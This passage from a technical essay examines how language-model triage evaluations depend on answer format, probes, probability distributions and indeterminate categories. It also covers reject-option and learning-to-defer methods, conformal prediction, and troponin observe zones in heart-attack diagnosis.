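The asthma case without measurements was difficult in every format. The six models answered D in four of 12 attempts with the original prompt and in two of 12 with a natural message and a letter answer. They did so in one of six free-text attempts with the original wording and in none of 12 with a natural message. Ramaswamy told NBC News that anyone with medical training would send the patient in one of the asthma scenarios to the emergency room. The physician who audited the replication did not agree that D was the only defensible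 answer for the asthma pair.

One physician's opinion cannot settle this. The disagreement matters less for the version with measurements, where all six models chose D every time they had to give a letter. For the version without measurements, some of the apparent error may reflect disagreement among doctors about the right answer.

### Answers that depend on a check

The free-text answers to the emergency vignettes were less alarming than a 50% under-triage rate suggests. The two judging models each rated 48 answers, and 48 of their 96 ratings were below D, all of them C. The answers rated C advised being seen the same day, often with instructions for when to go straight to the emergency department.

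The scale has no level for same-day advice, which falls between C, a wait of up to 48 hours, and D, leaving now. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they chose C, one level below the reference answer. They therefore gave "see a doctor within hours" the same level as "see a doctor the day after tomorrow".

Many answers also set a condition for more urgent care. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis but no laboratory results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of all 720 free-text answers to natural messages made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. For the four emergency vignettes, 34 of 48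 answers did so. These counts are approximate because they come from a keyword search.

A single letter cannot record such an answer because the answer is a rule that gives different patients different levels. Suppose 100 people with diabetes send the same message, and 40 of them would find high ketones if they checked. If all of them can and do check, the rule sends those 40 to the emergency department and the other 60 to a doctor later that day. D would send all 100 to the emergency department, and C would send none of them. Any letter gives the wrong instruction to some people the rule would have sorted correctly.

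This is the "test first" option from the ward nurse's example. Mount Sinai's scale offers four final decisions and no way to ask for a test. The models chose D in all 12 attempts when they had to answer the ketoacidosis message with a letter. When they answered in prose, one judge counted three of the 12 answers as D and the other counted six.

Counting every conditional answer as correct would be too generous, because such an answer protects only people who can do the check, understand the result and act on it. A test that ends after one message cannot measure how many would. The auditing physician judged 20 of 23 sampled answers to be safe, but this was one person's view of a small sample chosen to include difficult cases.

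Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so a model may really have given less urgent advice in prose than when it chose a letter. The experiment cannot separate this from the effect of converting prose into letters. The researchers propose a test in which a script supplies the patient's replies, so that the models can ask their questions before anyone scores the final advice.

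### Evidence from inside three open models

If format changes a model's answer, the cause might be how the model interprets the case or how it turns that interpretation into an answer. A follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), investigated these two possibilities using the same 60 vignettes and three small models whose internal states can be inspected.

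A language model reads text in short pieces and produces a long list of numbers for each one. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a **probe**, to predict from these numbers whether D was among the accepted levels for a case. They did this with the numbers produced while the model read the case, and again with those produced just before it began its answer. The table gives the probe's AUROC at both points when the model had to answer with a letter.

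| Model | Accuracy of free text compared with a letter | AUROC while reading | AUROC just before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +16.7 points | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −10.0 points | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.7 points | 1.00 | 0.53 |

While the models read the case, the probe could tell emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, regardless of answer format. Just before the answer, the probe was less accurate. Its accuracy fell to chance in Qwen3-8B, but the drop in the smallest model was not statistically significant. This suggests that format matters mainly when the model selects an answer.

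The smallest model did better with free text and the 12-billion-parameter one did worse, while the result for Qwen3-8B could be due to chance. A finding that one model does better with letters may therefore not apply to another, even one from the same family.

In 14 cases, the smallest model answered correctly in free text but chose the wrong letter, each time picking B instead of C. When the researchers shuffled the letters assigned to the triage levels, its accuracy with letters rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its 71.7% in free text. Most of the errors that the letter format seemed to cause therefore depended on which letter stood for which level. Shuffling did not help the other two models.

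Conditional answers do not explain the differences here. When the judges could use a fifth label for answers that did not commit to a level, they agreed on that label for only four of 60 cases with one model, two with another and none with the smallest. These models are much smaller than those in the earlier experiments, where most free-text answers were conditional.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. When the researchers altered internal features linked to format in the smallest model, at most two of its 60 answers changed. Some of the similarity between formats is also automatic, because these models process text from left to right and the case came before the answer instructions. Their internal states while processing the case therefore could not reflect those instructions.

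The near-perfect AUROCs may also be too high. The researchers tested the probe on one vignette at a time and trained it on the other 59, which included the other version of the same scenario. The probe could have learned to recognise the scenario instead of its urgency. But this does not explain the fall in AUROC before the answer, because the training set included the other version there too.

### One answer or the whole distribution

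Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. Suppose it divides its probability between three triage levels for two patients as follows:

| | Routine | Urgent | Emergency | Most likely level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 15% | 45% | 40% | Urgent |
| Patient B | 4% | 95% | 1% | Urgent |

If the model reports only its most likely level, both patients are labeled "urgent". But if the percentages are calibrated and the ward nurse's action threshold of 4.8% applies, patient A, at 40%, needs an emergency response and patient B, at 1%, does not. Reporting the most likely level would be the best policy only if all mistakes were equally bad, which is rarely true in triage.

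Patient A's single-word result is also unstable. If a slight change in wording moved three percentage points from "urgent" to "emergency", the model would report "emergency" even though its assessment had hardly changed. Small shifts like this might explain some of the large effects of format in the asthma case, where a model could go from never choosing the emergency letter to always recommending emergency care, but nobody measured the probabilities behind those answers.

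Research on language models that grade other models' writing shows that keeping only a single answer can discard useful information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four models on pairs of responses for which human preferences were known. In some tests, the models scored each response from 1 to 9. The usual method takes the model's most likely answer. The paper compared this with the average of all possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The average agreed better with human preferences in 92 of 120 comparisons.

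Most of the improvement in the tests with separate scores seems to come from breaking ties. On one set of 2,985 pairs, GPT-4o's most likely scores were equal for 17% of pairs, and each tie counted as half right. The averages picked the better response in 72% of those ties, 22 points more than the 50% credited for ties. Across all pairs, this accounts for about 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. For a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation accounts for about 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained.

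GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 20% of pairs on a scale from 1 to 99, slightly more often than on a scale from 1 to 9. By contrast, when a calculated score is grouped into categories, adding a cut-point never loses information. A hospital that asks a language model to choose from ten levels instead of five may get little extra detail.

Asking the models to reason before scoring also tended to concentrate their probability on fewer scores. For GPT-4o, the average spread fell by more than half. In scoring tests that used averages, the models did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons, so a narrow distribution after reasoning does not prove that the judgment is more accurate. These were older models and the task was judging text, so the result does not show that reasoning harms triage.

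If routine counts as 1, urgent as 2 and emergency as 3, an average would separate patient A (2.25) from patient B (1.97). But a patient with a 50% chance of being routine and a 50% chance of being an emergency would average 2, the same as a patient who is certainly urgent. For triage, the probability of an emergency is more useful than the average. Wang and colleagues found some support for focusing on the bad end of a distribution. Methods that lowered a response's rating for even a small chance of a low score often improved agreement with people, though sometimes only slightly.

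Asking the model how confident it is does not seem to be a good substitute. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and it did not predict accuracy after Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed for differences between vignettes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots rating their confidence in words chose "high" in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

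### Cases with two acceptable levels

The split between "urgent" and "emergency" for patient A reflects doubt about a fact, which a blood test might resolve. In other cases, doctors may know all the facts and still consider two levels reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when it can have more than one correct answer. They compare a forced choice, where each person picks one option, with a **response set**, where each person marks every option they consider reasonable.

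A forced choice mixes people's opinions with their habits for breaking ties. If errors are ignored, the share of people who pick C is

share who accept only C + share who accept both × chance that someone who accepts both picks C

Here is an invented case in which the acceptable levels are C, D or both:

| | Accept only C | Accept both | Accept only D | Pick C when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 30% | 50% | 20% | 70% |
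| AI system 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| AI system 2 | 70% | 0% | 30% | 70% |

System 1 accepts exactly the same levels as the doctors, but when it accepts both, it picks C only one time in five, while the doctors pick C four times in five. System 2 never accepts both levels, and it rules out D more than twice as often as the doctors do. A hospital that compared only the forced choices would conclude that system 2 matched the doctors perfectly.

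Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial language models to rate whether online comments were toxic. The model selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. They did not study triage, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

Mount Sinai's test addressed this problem for the physicians, who could accept two levels and did so for 30 of the 60 vignettes, but ChatGPT Health had to pick one. On the 24 vignettes where C and D were both acceptable, its score of 99.5% does not show how often it sent people to hospital immediately rather than telling them to wait a day or two. An answer could also change without affecting the score. In vignettes with two acceptable levels, ChatGPT Health's answer shifted 13.3% of the time when family or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when they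 had not. The answer shifted 40 times across both conditions, but only 18 answers to these vignettes fell outside the accepted levels, so at least 22 of the shifted answers still counted as correct.

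## When an unclear category pays, in theory

A scale of low, medium and high can label a case "medium" for different reasons. The patient's risk may really be moderate. A chatbot may lack one fact, such as a ketone reading, needed to decide where the patient should go. Or the patient may have a disease that was missing from the risk model's training data, in which case a specialist is needed. A separate unclear category is useful only if it picks out the cases that would benefit from being handed over.

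### Five kinds of case in a medium band

The examples in this table are invented.

| Why the case is in the middle | Example | What it needs next | Does it need an expert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is moderate and well measured | Complete readings, many similar past patients, risk of 10% | The usual response to a 10% risk, such as closer observation | No |
| Data are missing | Nobody has taken the blood pressure | A blood pressure reading | No |
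| Findings conflict | Oxygen saturation of 82% in a patient who is chatting comfortably | A repeat reading | Only if the conflict remains |
| The patient is unlike the training data | A rare metabolic disease | Someone who knows the disease | Yes |
| The answer turns on one fact | A head injury in someone who may take blood thinners | One question to the patient | No |

Only the patient with the rare disease clearly needs an expert. Any nurse can take a blood pressure or ask about blood thinners, and the strange oxygen reading may disappear once someone warms the patient's fingers. A specialist can do little to improve the well-measured 10% estimate without examining the patient or getting information the model lacked.

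A classifier with a **reject option** may decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides the reasons for declining into ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when the model cannot determine the answer from the information it has. Patients with identical readings may have different outcomes, or the model may be too simple, like the straight-line model in Abu Dhabi that learned almost nothing from temperature. More records of the same kind would fix neither problem. A case is novel when it differs too much from the training data, perhaps because of a broken sensor, a rare condition or a change in the population.

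An ordinary risk model cannot detect unfamiliar cases. It learns how the outcome depends on the readings, but not which combinations of readings are common, so a model trained on adults will also produce a probability for a toddler. That probability could be 1%, 10% or 60%, so unfamiliar cases can fall in any risk band, and a hospital that looks for them only in the medium band will miss some. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that checks how closely a new case resembles the training data before the model makes a prediction. Such a filter usually doesn't use outcomes, so it cannot detect ambiguous cases, and a hospital that wants to catch those too needs a separate check for them.

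When one missing fact would settle a case, a triage system needs to be able to ask for it, as well as decide or hand the case over. Without that option, it has to hand over a case that lacks only a blood result just as it would a baffling illness. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tested Qwen, Gemini and GPT models on 200 matched sets of clinical evidence. The models could decide, request one more item from a list of hidden evidence, or defer to a clinician. They chose quite different actions given identical evidence, so adding the option to ask does not guarantee that a model will use it well.

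Older models were poor at recognising what kind of help they needed. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025), they had to choose between looking something up, asking the user and reasoning further, and even Llama-3-70B did badly. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), a model instead answers the same question several times, and a second model judges whether the answers differ because the question is ambiguous, because knowledge is missing, or both. If the first model assumes high ketones in half its answers to a patient's message and recommends the emergency department, but assumes normal ketones in the other half and does not, the disagreement shows that the patient needs to be asked about ketones.

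### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

A hospital could also keep its risk bands and show confidence next to them. The IPCC, the climate panel, rates confidence on a separate scale from likelihood. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how well it agrees (low, medium or high). Under the guidance, they should not treat confidence as a probability.

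Under one of its rules, authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The phrase stands for a probability of 33% to 66%. When both evidence and agreement are poor, authors describe them instead of giving a likelihood. A hospital could similarly forbid "medium" for a patient whose blood pressure nobody has taken.

Three risk bands and five levels of confidence make 15 combinations, which is too many for a busy nurse. The IPCC avoids some of this by letting authors omit confidence when it is high and they have given a probability. A triage screen could likewise show confidence only when it is low, and give the reason, as in "Medium, but no blood pressure" or "No rating: unlike past patients". Staff would then know whether to take a blood pressure reading or call a consultant.

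Two scales also need rules for using them together. IPCC author teams have combined theirs in different ways, despite written guidance. A hospital would have to decide what staff should do when confidence is low, including how low it must be to justify an expert's time.

### Chow's rule for handing over a case

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a machine that may refuse to classify a pattern. In the general form given by *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the machine should abstain when the expected loss from its best prediction exceeds the cost of abstaining. That cost is fixed. In triage, however, an expert then has to decide and may also be wrong, so the cost has two parts. The system should hand over a case when

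system's expected loss > cost of review + expert's expected loss

Take the ward nurse's costs again: 20 units for a miss and 1 for a false escalation, which means 20p for waiting and 1 − p for escalating at a risk of p. The system would choose whichever is smaller. If c is the cost of review and expert error together, deferral pays when both options cost more than c:

c/20 < p < 1 − c

Suppose the expert is an experienced nurse who talks to the patient and reads the notes. The time spent on the review counts as a loss of 0.2 units, and the nurse's errors add an average loss of 0.4, so c is 0.6. The system should then defer patients with risks between 3% and 40%. If c rises to 0.85 because the nurse is busier or makes more mistakes, the range shrinks to 4.25–15%.

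| Predicted risk | Patients | System's better option | Its expected loss | Defer if c = 0.6? | Defer if c = 0.85? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | Wait | 0.20 | No | No |
| 4% | 250 | Wait | 0.80 | Yes | No |
| 6% | 100 | Escalate | 0.94 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 60 | Escalate | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| 18% | 50 | Escalate | 0.82 | Yes | No |
| 25% | 24 | Escalate | 0.75 | Yes | No |
| 50% | 16 | Escalate | 0.50 | No | No |
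| **Patients deferred** | | | | **484** | **160** |

Without deferral, the total expected loss for the 1,000 patients is 515 units. Deferral reduces the total to 398 when c is 0.6, but only to 503 when c is 0.85. Raising the loss from review and error by about 40% therefore removes nine-tenths of the benefit.

The system should never defer if the loss from a review exceeds about 0.95, because that is the most it can expect to lose by choosing the better of waiting and escalating. This maximum occurs at the action threshold of 1/21, where both options have an expected loss of 20/21. For example, if "expert review" means that the senior doctor comes to the bedside, the review is the same as escalating, and the unclear category only gives it another name.

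The range for deferral lies around the action threshold, not around 50%. People often state Chow's rule as rejecting a case when the probability of the most likely answer is too low, but that version assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. With a minimum of 70%, it would defer only the 16 patients at 50%, for whom the decision is easy, since the expected loss is 10 units for waiting and 0.5 for escalating. It would not defer the patients at 4% and 6%, for whom the choice is closest, because the model gives each of them at least a 94% chance of being fine.

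The range also does not match the medium band. When c is 0.6, the patients who should be deferred include all 210 in the medium band, but also 250 from the low band and 24 from the high band. A hospital that sends only patients labelled "medium" to an expert would miss those other 274. When c is 0.85, the same hospital would send 50 medium patients to an expert who should not be deferred.

The calculation assumes that the expert's errors cause the same loss for every patient, which is probably untrue. The blood test in the earlier example involved the same kind of comparison, but its errors caused a greater loss for patients at higher risk, and it was worth doing when the risk was between about 2.2% and 21%. If the system's probability is correct for the readings it has, an expert who sees only those readings cannot expect a smaller loss than the system. Deferral then cannot reduce the expected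 loss, however little time or money the review takes. The expert has to add something, such as a physical examination, a conversation with the patient or knowledge of a rare disease.

### Learning where the expert does better

If the expert's advantage varies between patients, the system has to learn where it is greatest. Researchers call this **learning to defer**. Madras and colleagues introduced the problem, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a method that needs only small changes to an ordinary classifier:

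1. Collect past cases with the information the system would have had, the correct answer and the expert's decision.
2. Add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers.
3. Train the model to give the correct answer on every case, and also to give "defer" on cases the expert got right.
4. For a new case, take the answer with the highest output. If that is "defer", the expert decides.

The training penalty for a case is −log q(y), plus −log q(defer) if the expert was right, where q(y) is the share of its output that the model assigns to the correct answer and q(defer) is the share it assigns to deferring. With enough data and a flexible enough model, these shares become proportional to the probability that each answer is correct and the probability that the expert is right.

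For example, suppose 30% of patients with certain readings need surgery. If surgeons judge 85% of such patients correctly, the outputs for "no surgery", "surgery" and "defer" are in the ratio 70 : 30 : 85, so the model defers. If surgeons are right only 60% of the time, the ratio is 70 : 30 : 60 and the model answers "no surgery". That answer would be dangerous in triage, because this version counts a missed operation and a needless one as equally bad. A hospital would need Mozannar and Sontag's more general version, which sets a separate penalty for each error.

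The model has no access to what the surgeon observes, but it can still learn that surgeons do well on a certain kind of patient, perhaps because they can feel whether the abdomen is rigid. It can then pass those patients to the surgeons.

A simpler method trains one model to classify cases and another to predict when the expert will be right, then defers to the expert when the second model is more confident than the first. But the classifier is also trained on cases the expert will handle, which can make it less accurate on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag give an invented example with two groups of cases that a single straight line cannot classify well together. A simple model trained on all the cases does badly on both groups. If the expert is reliable on one group, it is better to fit the model only to the other. In 200 artificial datasets of this type, training the classifier and the deferral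 rule together raised the combined accuracy of model and expert by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

Improving accuracy this way can take a lot of the expert's time. In a test with photographs of everyday objects and animals, joint training raised the combined accuracy of model and human from 95.1% to 96.3%, but the model handed over 48% of the images, compared with 21% under the simpler method. The training loss was designed to reduce errors and did not account for the expert's time.

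*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that training with this loss, or with several later ones, can fail to find an error-free combination of classifier and deferral rule even when the chosen type of model includes one. The method's first step may be a bigger obstacle for hospitals, because they rarely know the correct answer for every past case. In the Johns Hopkins falls study, nobody could tell whether patients given intensive precautions would have fallen without them.

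### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

**Conformal prediction** is a way to report every answer that the data do not rule out, with a guarantee on how often the true answer is among them. It works with almost any model. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, use it to decide when a model should decline to answer. In its simplest practical form, it works like this:

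1. Train the model, then set aside some other cases with known outcomes for calibration.
2. Choose a measure of how strange a case looks with a given label, such as one minus the probability that the model assigns to that label.
3. Calculate the strangeness of each calibration case with its true label.
4. Try each possible label on the new patient, and find the share of cases, including the new one, that are at least as strange.
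5. Keep every label whose share is above a chosen error rate, ε.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and ε is 10%. With the label "will deteriorate", 30 calibration cases are at least as strange as the new patient. Counting the patient too, the share is 31/100, which is above ε, so the label stays. With the label "will not deteriorate", only four calibration cases are at least as strange, so the share is 5/100, which is below ε, and the label is removed. The system can report the one remaining label as its answer. If both labels had stayed, the case would be ambiguous, and if neither had, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues would call it novel.

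Whether an empty set indicates novelty depends on the measure of strangeness. One of their tests uses the distance to the most similar past case with the same label. An unusual patient is far from every past case, so both labels look strange. One minus the model's probability for a label cannot detect novelty this way. A patient unlike anyone in the training data may get a confident 1% and an ordinary one-label set, while a familiar patient whose probability is near 50% can get an empty set.

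The guarantee is that the set contains the true label at least 1 − ε of the time, provided that new patients resemble the calibration cases. Jessica (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, explains that doctors like prediction sets because they resemble a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. She warns that people can misread what the method promises. One natural mistake is to think that a 5% error rate applies to the cases the system answers. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is, so for the one-label sets

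error rate = (ε − share of empty sets) ÷ share of one-label sets

If ε is 5%, no sets are empty, and 40% of sets contain one label, the system is wrong on 12.5% of the patients it gives a single label. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used different and sometimes incorrect formulas for this rate. The formula above is exact only in an idealised setting where the system learns each true outcome before its next prediction. With a fixed calibration set, it needs a further correction.

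An overall guarantee can also mislead when an outcome is rare. In the worked example, a system that labels all 1,000 patients "will not deteriorate" is right 95% of the time, so it meets a 95% guarantee while missing all 50 patients who deteriorate. Calibrating each outcome separately solves this, because the guarantee then also holds among patients who deteriorate.

Newer methods provide guarantees for the specific groups that matter in triage. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* limits the share of errors among patients for whom the system acts, and gives the rest prediction sets with a separate guarantee. *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, by Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, sorts head CT scans into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups. The hospital chooses how often the high-risk and low-risk labels must each be right. The method then tries different cut-points on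 local scans and keeps those for which even a pessimistic estimate of the error rate is acceptable. It labels the scans in between "uncertain".

When the targets were 90% for the high-risk label and 95% for the low-risk label, 14% of scans fell in the uncertain group. But on a second set of 827 scans, the low-risk label missed its target. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the calibration labels, which came from routine reports. Those reports were more likely to have missed abnormalities than the senior neuroradiologist who carefully read all 827 scans in the second set.

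### Conditions for the category to pay

Chow's inequality compares the system's loss with the expert's and adds the cost of review. In practice, an unclear category reduces harm only under four conditions:

- The system's confidence is a usable guide to where it goes wrong.
- The expert does enough better on those cases to cover the cost of review.
- The expert has time for them.
- The patient can safely wait for the answer.

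Abstaining on low-confidence cases can lower a system's accuracy on the rest if its confidence doesn't track its accuracy. Suppose a system is right on 80% of its low-confidence cases, 60% of its medium-confidence cases and 90% of its high-confidence cases, with 100 of each. It is right on 76.7% overall. If it hands over the low-confidence cases, its accuracy on the rest falls to 75%. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that accuracy never falls as the confidence cut-off rises if and only if the system is no more accurate, on average, on the cases removed at each step than on those that remain. A hospital can check this condition on past cases before it introduces the unclear category.

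Doku argues that whether abstaining reduces error depends on why the system is uncertain. In one test, a program predicted film ratings and used the number of past ratings as its measure of confidence. For new users, its typical error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 stars as it abstained on up to a quarter of its predictions. But when it predicted later ratings from earlier ones, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 and then rose to 1.035, which was worse than never abstaining. People's tastes had changed, and the number of old ratings did not reflect that. Moving the cut-off to fit recent data did not help, but measuring confidence by the disagreement between five versions of the model reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

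This failure comes from a single set of film ratings, so it is a warning about drift but can't be used to estimate the effect in hospitals. When a model assigned patients to care pathways across 10,000 hospital stays, its accuracy rose steadily with its confidence. Accuracy was 35% overall and 86% among the most confident 8% of cases. The confidence measure passed Doku's check, but a hospital that wanted 86% accuracy would have had to hand over the other 92% of cases.

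Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities as well as a correct ranking, because it compares a probability with a cost. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and suggests a separate threshold for each class. In the earlier example, the outbreak raises the true risk to 7.7% for the 250 patients whose displayed risk is 4%. If c is 0.85, a displayed risk of 4% is just below the range for deferral, so the system neither defers nor escalates these patients. Waiting now costs 1.54 units per patient, almost twice the cost of a review.

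Language models may not provide a usable probability. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had two small Qwen models answer medical exam questions 20 times each and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. Unless all 20 answers agreed, accuracy barely changed with the level of agreement. Even when they all agreed, the models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. Agreement was much more informative for mathematics problems, so a hospital can't assume that a confidence measure that works elsewhere will work for triage.

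The expert's advantage also has to hold for the patients who get deferred. An expert who is better on average may be no better on the hardest cases, and combining two decision-makers can produce results that neither would produce alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets that might contain hate speech, using a simulated expert. They measured how much more often harmless tweets were flagged when written in African-American English than when not. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 for the expert. When the simpler method chose between the classifier and the expert by confidence, the gap was 45 points.

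When reviews are scarce, they should go to patients near the action threshold rather than those at highest risk, because a review only determines who gets help. Suppose the experienced nurse can review 90 patients and c is 0.6. Each review of a patient at 6% risk saves 0.94 − 0.6 = 0.34 units, so 90 of them save about 31. Reviewing the 90 patients at highest risk saves only 13, because nearly all of them should be escalated anyway. In the earlier example, the 90 places with a senior doctor were the help itself, so the highest-risk patients were the right ones to choose.

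Deferring a case does more harm when others are already waiting. Standard methods for learning to defer assign a fixed loss to each deferral. Lykouris (2024) points out in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that deferring posts to human moderators itself creates delay, which should also count as a loss. Saketos and colleagues calculate the best policy for an expert with a backlog. Their loss from deferral includes the extra waiting that each new case causes for those behind it, so the system defers less as the queue grows. If each waiting case added 0.05 to c on the ward, the range for deferral would be 3% to 40% with nobody waiting and 4.25% to 15% with five waiting. With eight waiting, c would be 1.0 and nobody should join the queue.

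In Saketos and colleagues' model, deferring fewer cases reduces feedback, because the system learns whether it was right only when an expert reviews the case. If a few lucky answers make it look reliable, it stops deferring similar cases and gets no feedback that could correct the estimate. Their solution is to have the system use the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, which sends more cases to the expert until the evidence improves. A hospital gets some feedback anyway, because patients whom the system wrongly reassures may come back sicker, but sending a small random sample of confident cases for review would be safer than relying on those returns.

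The last condition depends on what happens to patients while they wait. Suppose the delay does 2 units of harm to a patient who will deteriorate, a tenth of the harm of a miss. The expected loss from deferral is then 0.6 + 2p, and the range of risks where deferral is the best choice shrinks from 3–40% to about 3.3–13.3%. It is now better to escalate the 74 patients at 18% and 25% at once than to wait for an opinion. An unclear category therefore needs a default response and a time limit. For example, staff could observe an unclear patient as if the risk were high, and escalate if no expert has answered within 15 minutes.

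## What medicine's indeterminate results show

Doctors already use official categories that mean "cannot say yet", and researchers have followed thousands of patients in them. When a blood test for a heart attack is unclear, the patient gets another within hours. An unclear thyroid sample usually leads to a second biopsy, with no firm deadline. An unclear gene variant often gets no follow-up until new evidence appears, which can take years. Comparing the three gives a rough test of the idea that an unclear category works when it triggers a specific next step with a time limit, and fails when cases stay in it.

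### The "observe" zone for suspected heart attacks

Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. Under the European 0/1-hour pathway, staff measure it when the patient arrives and again an hour later. With one common test, the cut-points in nanograms per litre are:

- **Rule out:** a first value below 5 if symptoms began more than three hours ago, or a first value below 12 with a change of less than 3
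- **Rule in:** a first value of 52 or more, or a change of at least 5
- **Observe:** everyone else

The pathway resembles the earlier two-threshold model, in which patients whose results fall between the thresholds have another test. *Characterization of the observe zone of the ESC 2015 high-sensitivity cardiac troponin* (Nestelberger, Wildi and colleagues, 2016) describes the observe zone at several hospitals. *Identification of patients with suspected NSTE-ACS in the observe zone* (Yildirim, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives later figures from two German hospitals.

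| Hospitals | Patients in the zone | Heart attack | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several (2016) | 523 of 2,213 (24%) | 15% | 14% within 720 days |
| Heidelberg | 961 of 4,413 (22%) | 7.2% | 5.1% within a year |
| Hamburg | 589 of 2,303 (26%) | Not reported | 7.6% within a year |

The zone can be larger than this. Chapman and Mills (2020), in *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin and the early rule out of myocardial infarction*, discuss a meta-analysis in which the zone's share of patients ranged from 22.4% to 37.1%. Within a year, 8.1% of the patients in the zone had died or had a major cardiac event, compared with 10% of those the pathway had ruled in.

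Most of these patients are not having a heart attack. Nestelberger and colleagues found that 38% had symptoms not caused by heart disease, 24% had a heart problem unrelated to the coronary arteries, and 21% had unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but has no lasting damage. Many were elderly men with existing coronary disease. Old age and poor kidney function can keep troponin slightly raised for years.

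Other information can separate some of these patients by risk. Yildirim and colleagues used the GRACE score, which combines age, pulse, blood pressure and five other items. In Heidelberg, 5 of 362 patients with a low score died within a year (1.4%), compared with 27 of 234 with a high score (11.5%). The death rate among patients with a low score was higher in Hamburg, where 7 of 171 died (4.1%).

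### What a third blood test can settle

European guidelines now recommend a third troponin measurement three hours after the first. Suppose a patient's values are 20 on arrival, 21 after an hour and 22 after three. One European rule for the third test rules out a heart attack, because a value that starts above 14 has to change by more than 20% to indicate one. A stricter rule from the international APACE study rules out a heart attack only if the final value is below 15 and the change is less than 4. It rules one in only if the change is at least 6, so this patient stays in the indeterminate zone.

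*Resolving the observe zone* compared the two rules on 212 Heidelberg patients and set the results beside those from APACE:

| | European rule: heart attacks missed | APACE rule: heart attacks missed | APACE rule: patients still in the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg | 11 of 36 | 5 of 36 | More than half |
| APACE | 80 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 64% |

The European rule gives every patient a definite result, but many of its negative results are wrong. The APACE rule misses fewer heart attacks because it allows a second indeterminate result. It missed only one in the APACE study, but that probably overstates its accuracy, since researchers developed the rule in that study and it did less well in Heidelberg.

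The Heidelberg patients came to hospital between 2016 and 2018, when the third test was optional, and only 22.3% of those in the zone had it. Doctors seem to have chosen whom to retest fairly well, since 17% of the retested patients had a heart attack, compared with about 4% of the rest. Still, 32 of the 68 heart attacks in the zone were among patients who never had the third test.

Hospitals can also use a pathway with no observe zone. *The Evolution of Accelerated Diagnostic Protocols for Suspected Myocardial Infarction* (Hatherley, Collinson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scottish one, High-STEACS, that sorts all patients into two groups within about three hours. It detected roughly 98% of heart attacks in the population where researchers developed it, but a smaller share in American hospitals. Glaeser, Lopez-Ayala and colleagues (2026) compared it directly with the European pathway,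 using one type of troponin test. High-STEACS settled more cases, but the European pathway had higher sensitivity and specificity. Hatherley and colleagues likewise credit the observe zone with keeping the other two answers accurate.

A better model can shrink the indeterminate zone, though only modestly so far. In *Machine learning for diagnosing non-ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction*, a machine-learning system left 22.9% of 1,915 patients in the zone, compared with 27.2% under the European pathway. Sensitivity was nearly the same (98.2% against 98.7%), but the share of ruled-in patients who had a heart attack fell from 68.4% to 62.9%. Part of the reduction therefore came from classifying patients whom the older pathway had sensibly left indeterminate. The system helped more when it had only the first blood sample, when it could classify 32.1% of patients instead of 14.9%.

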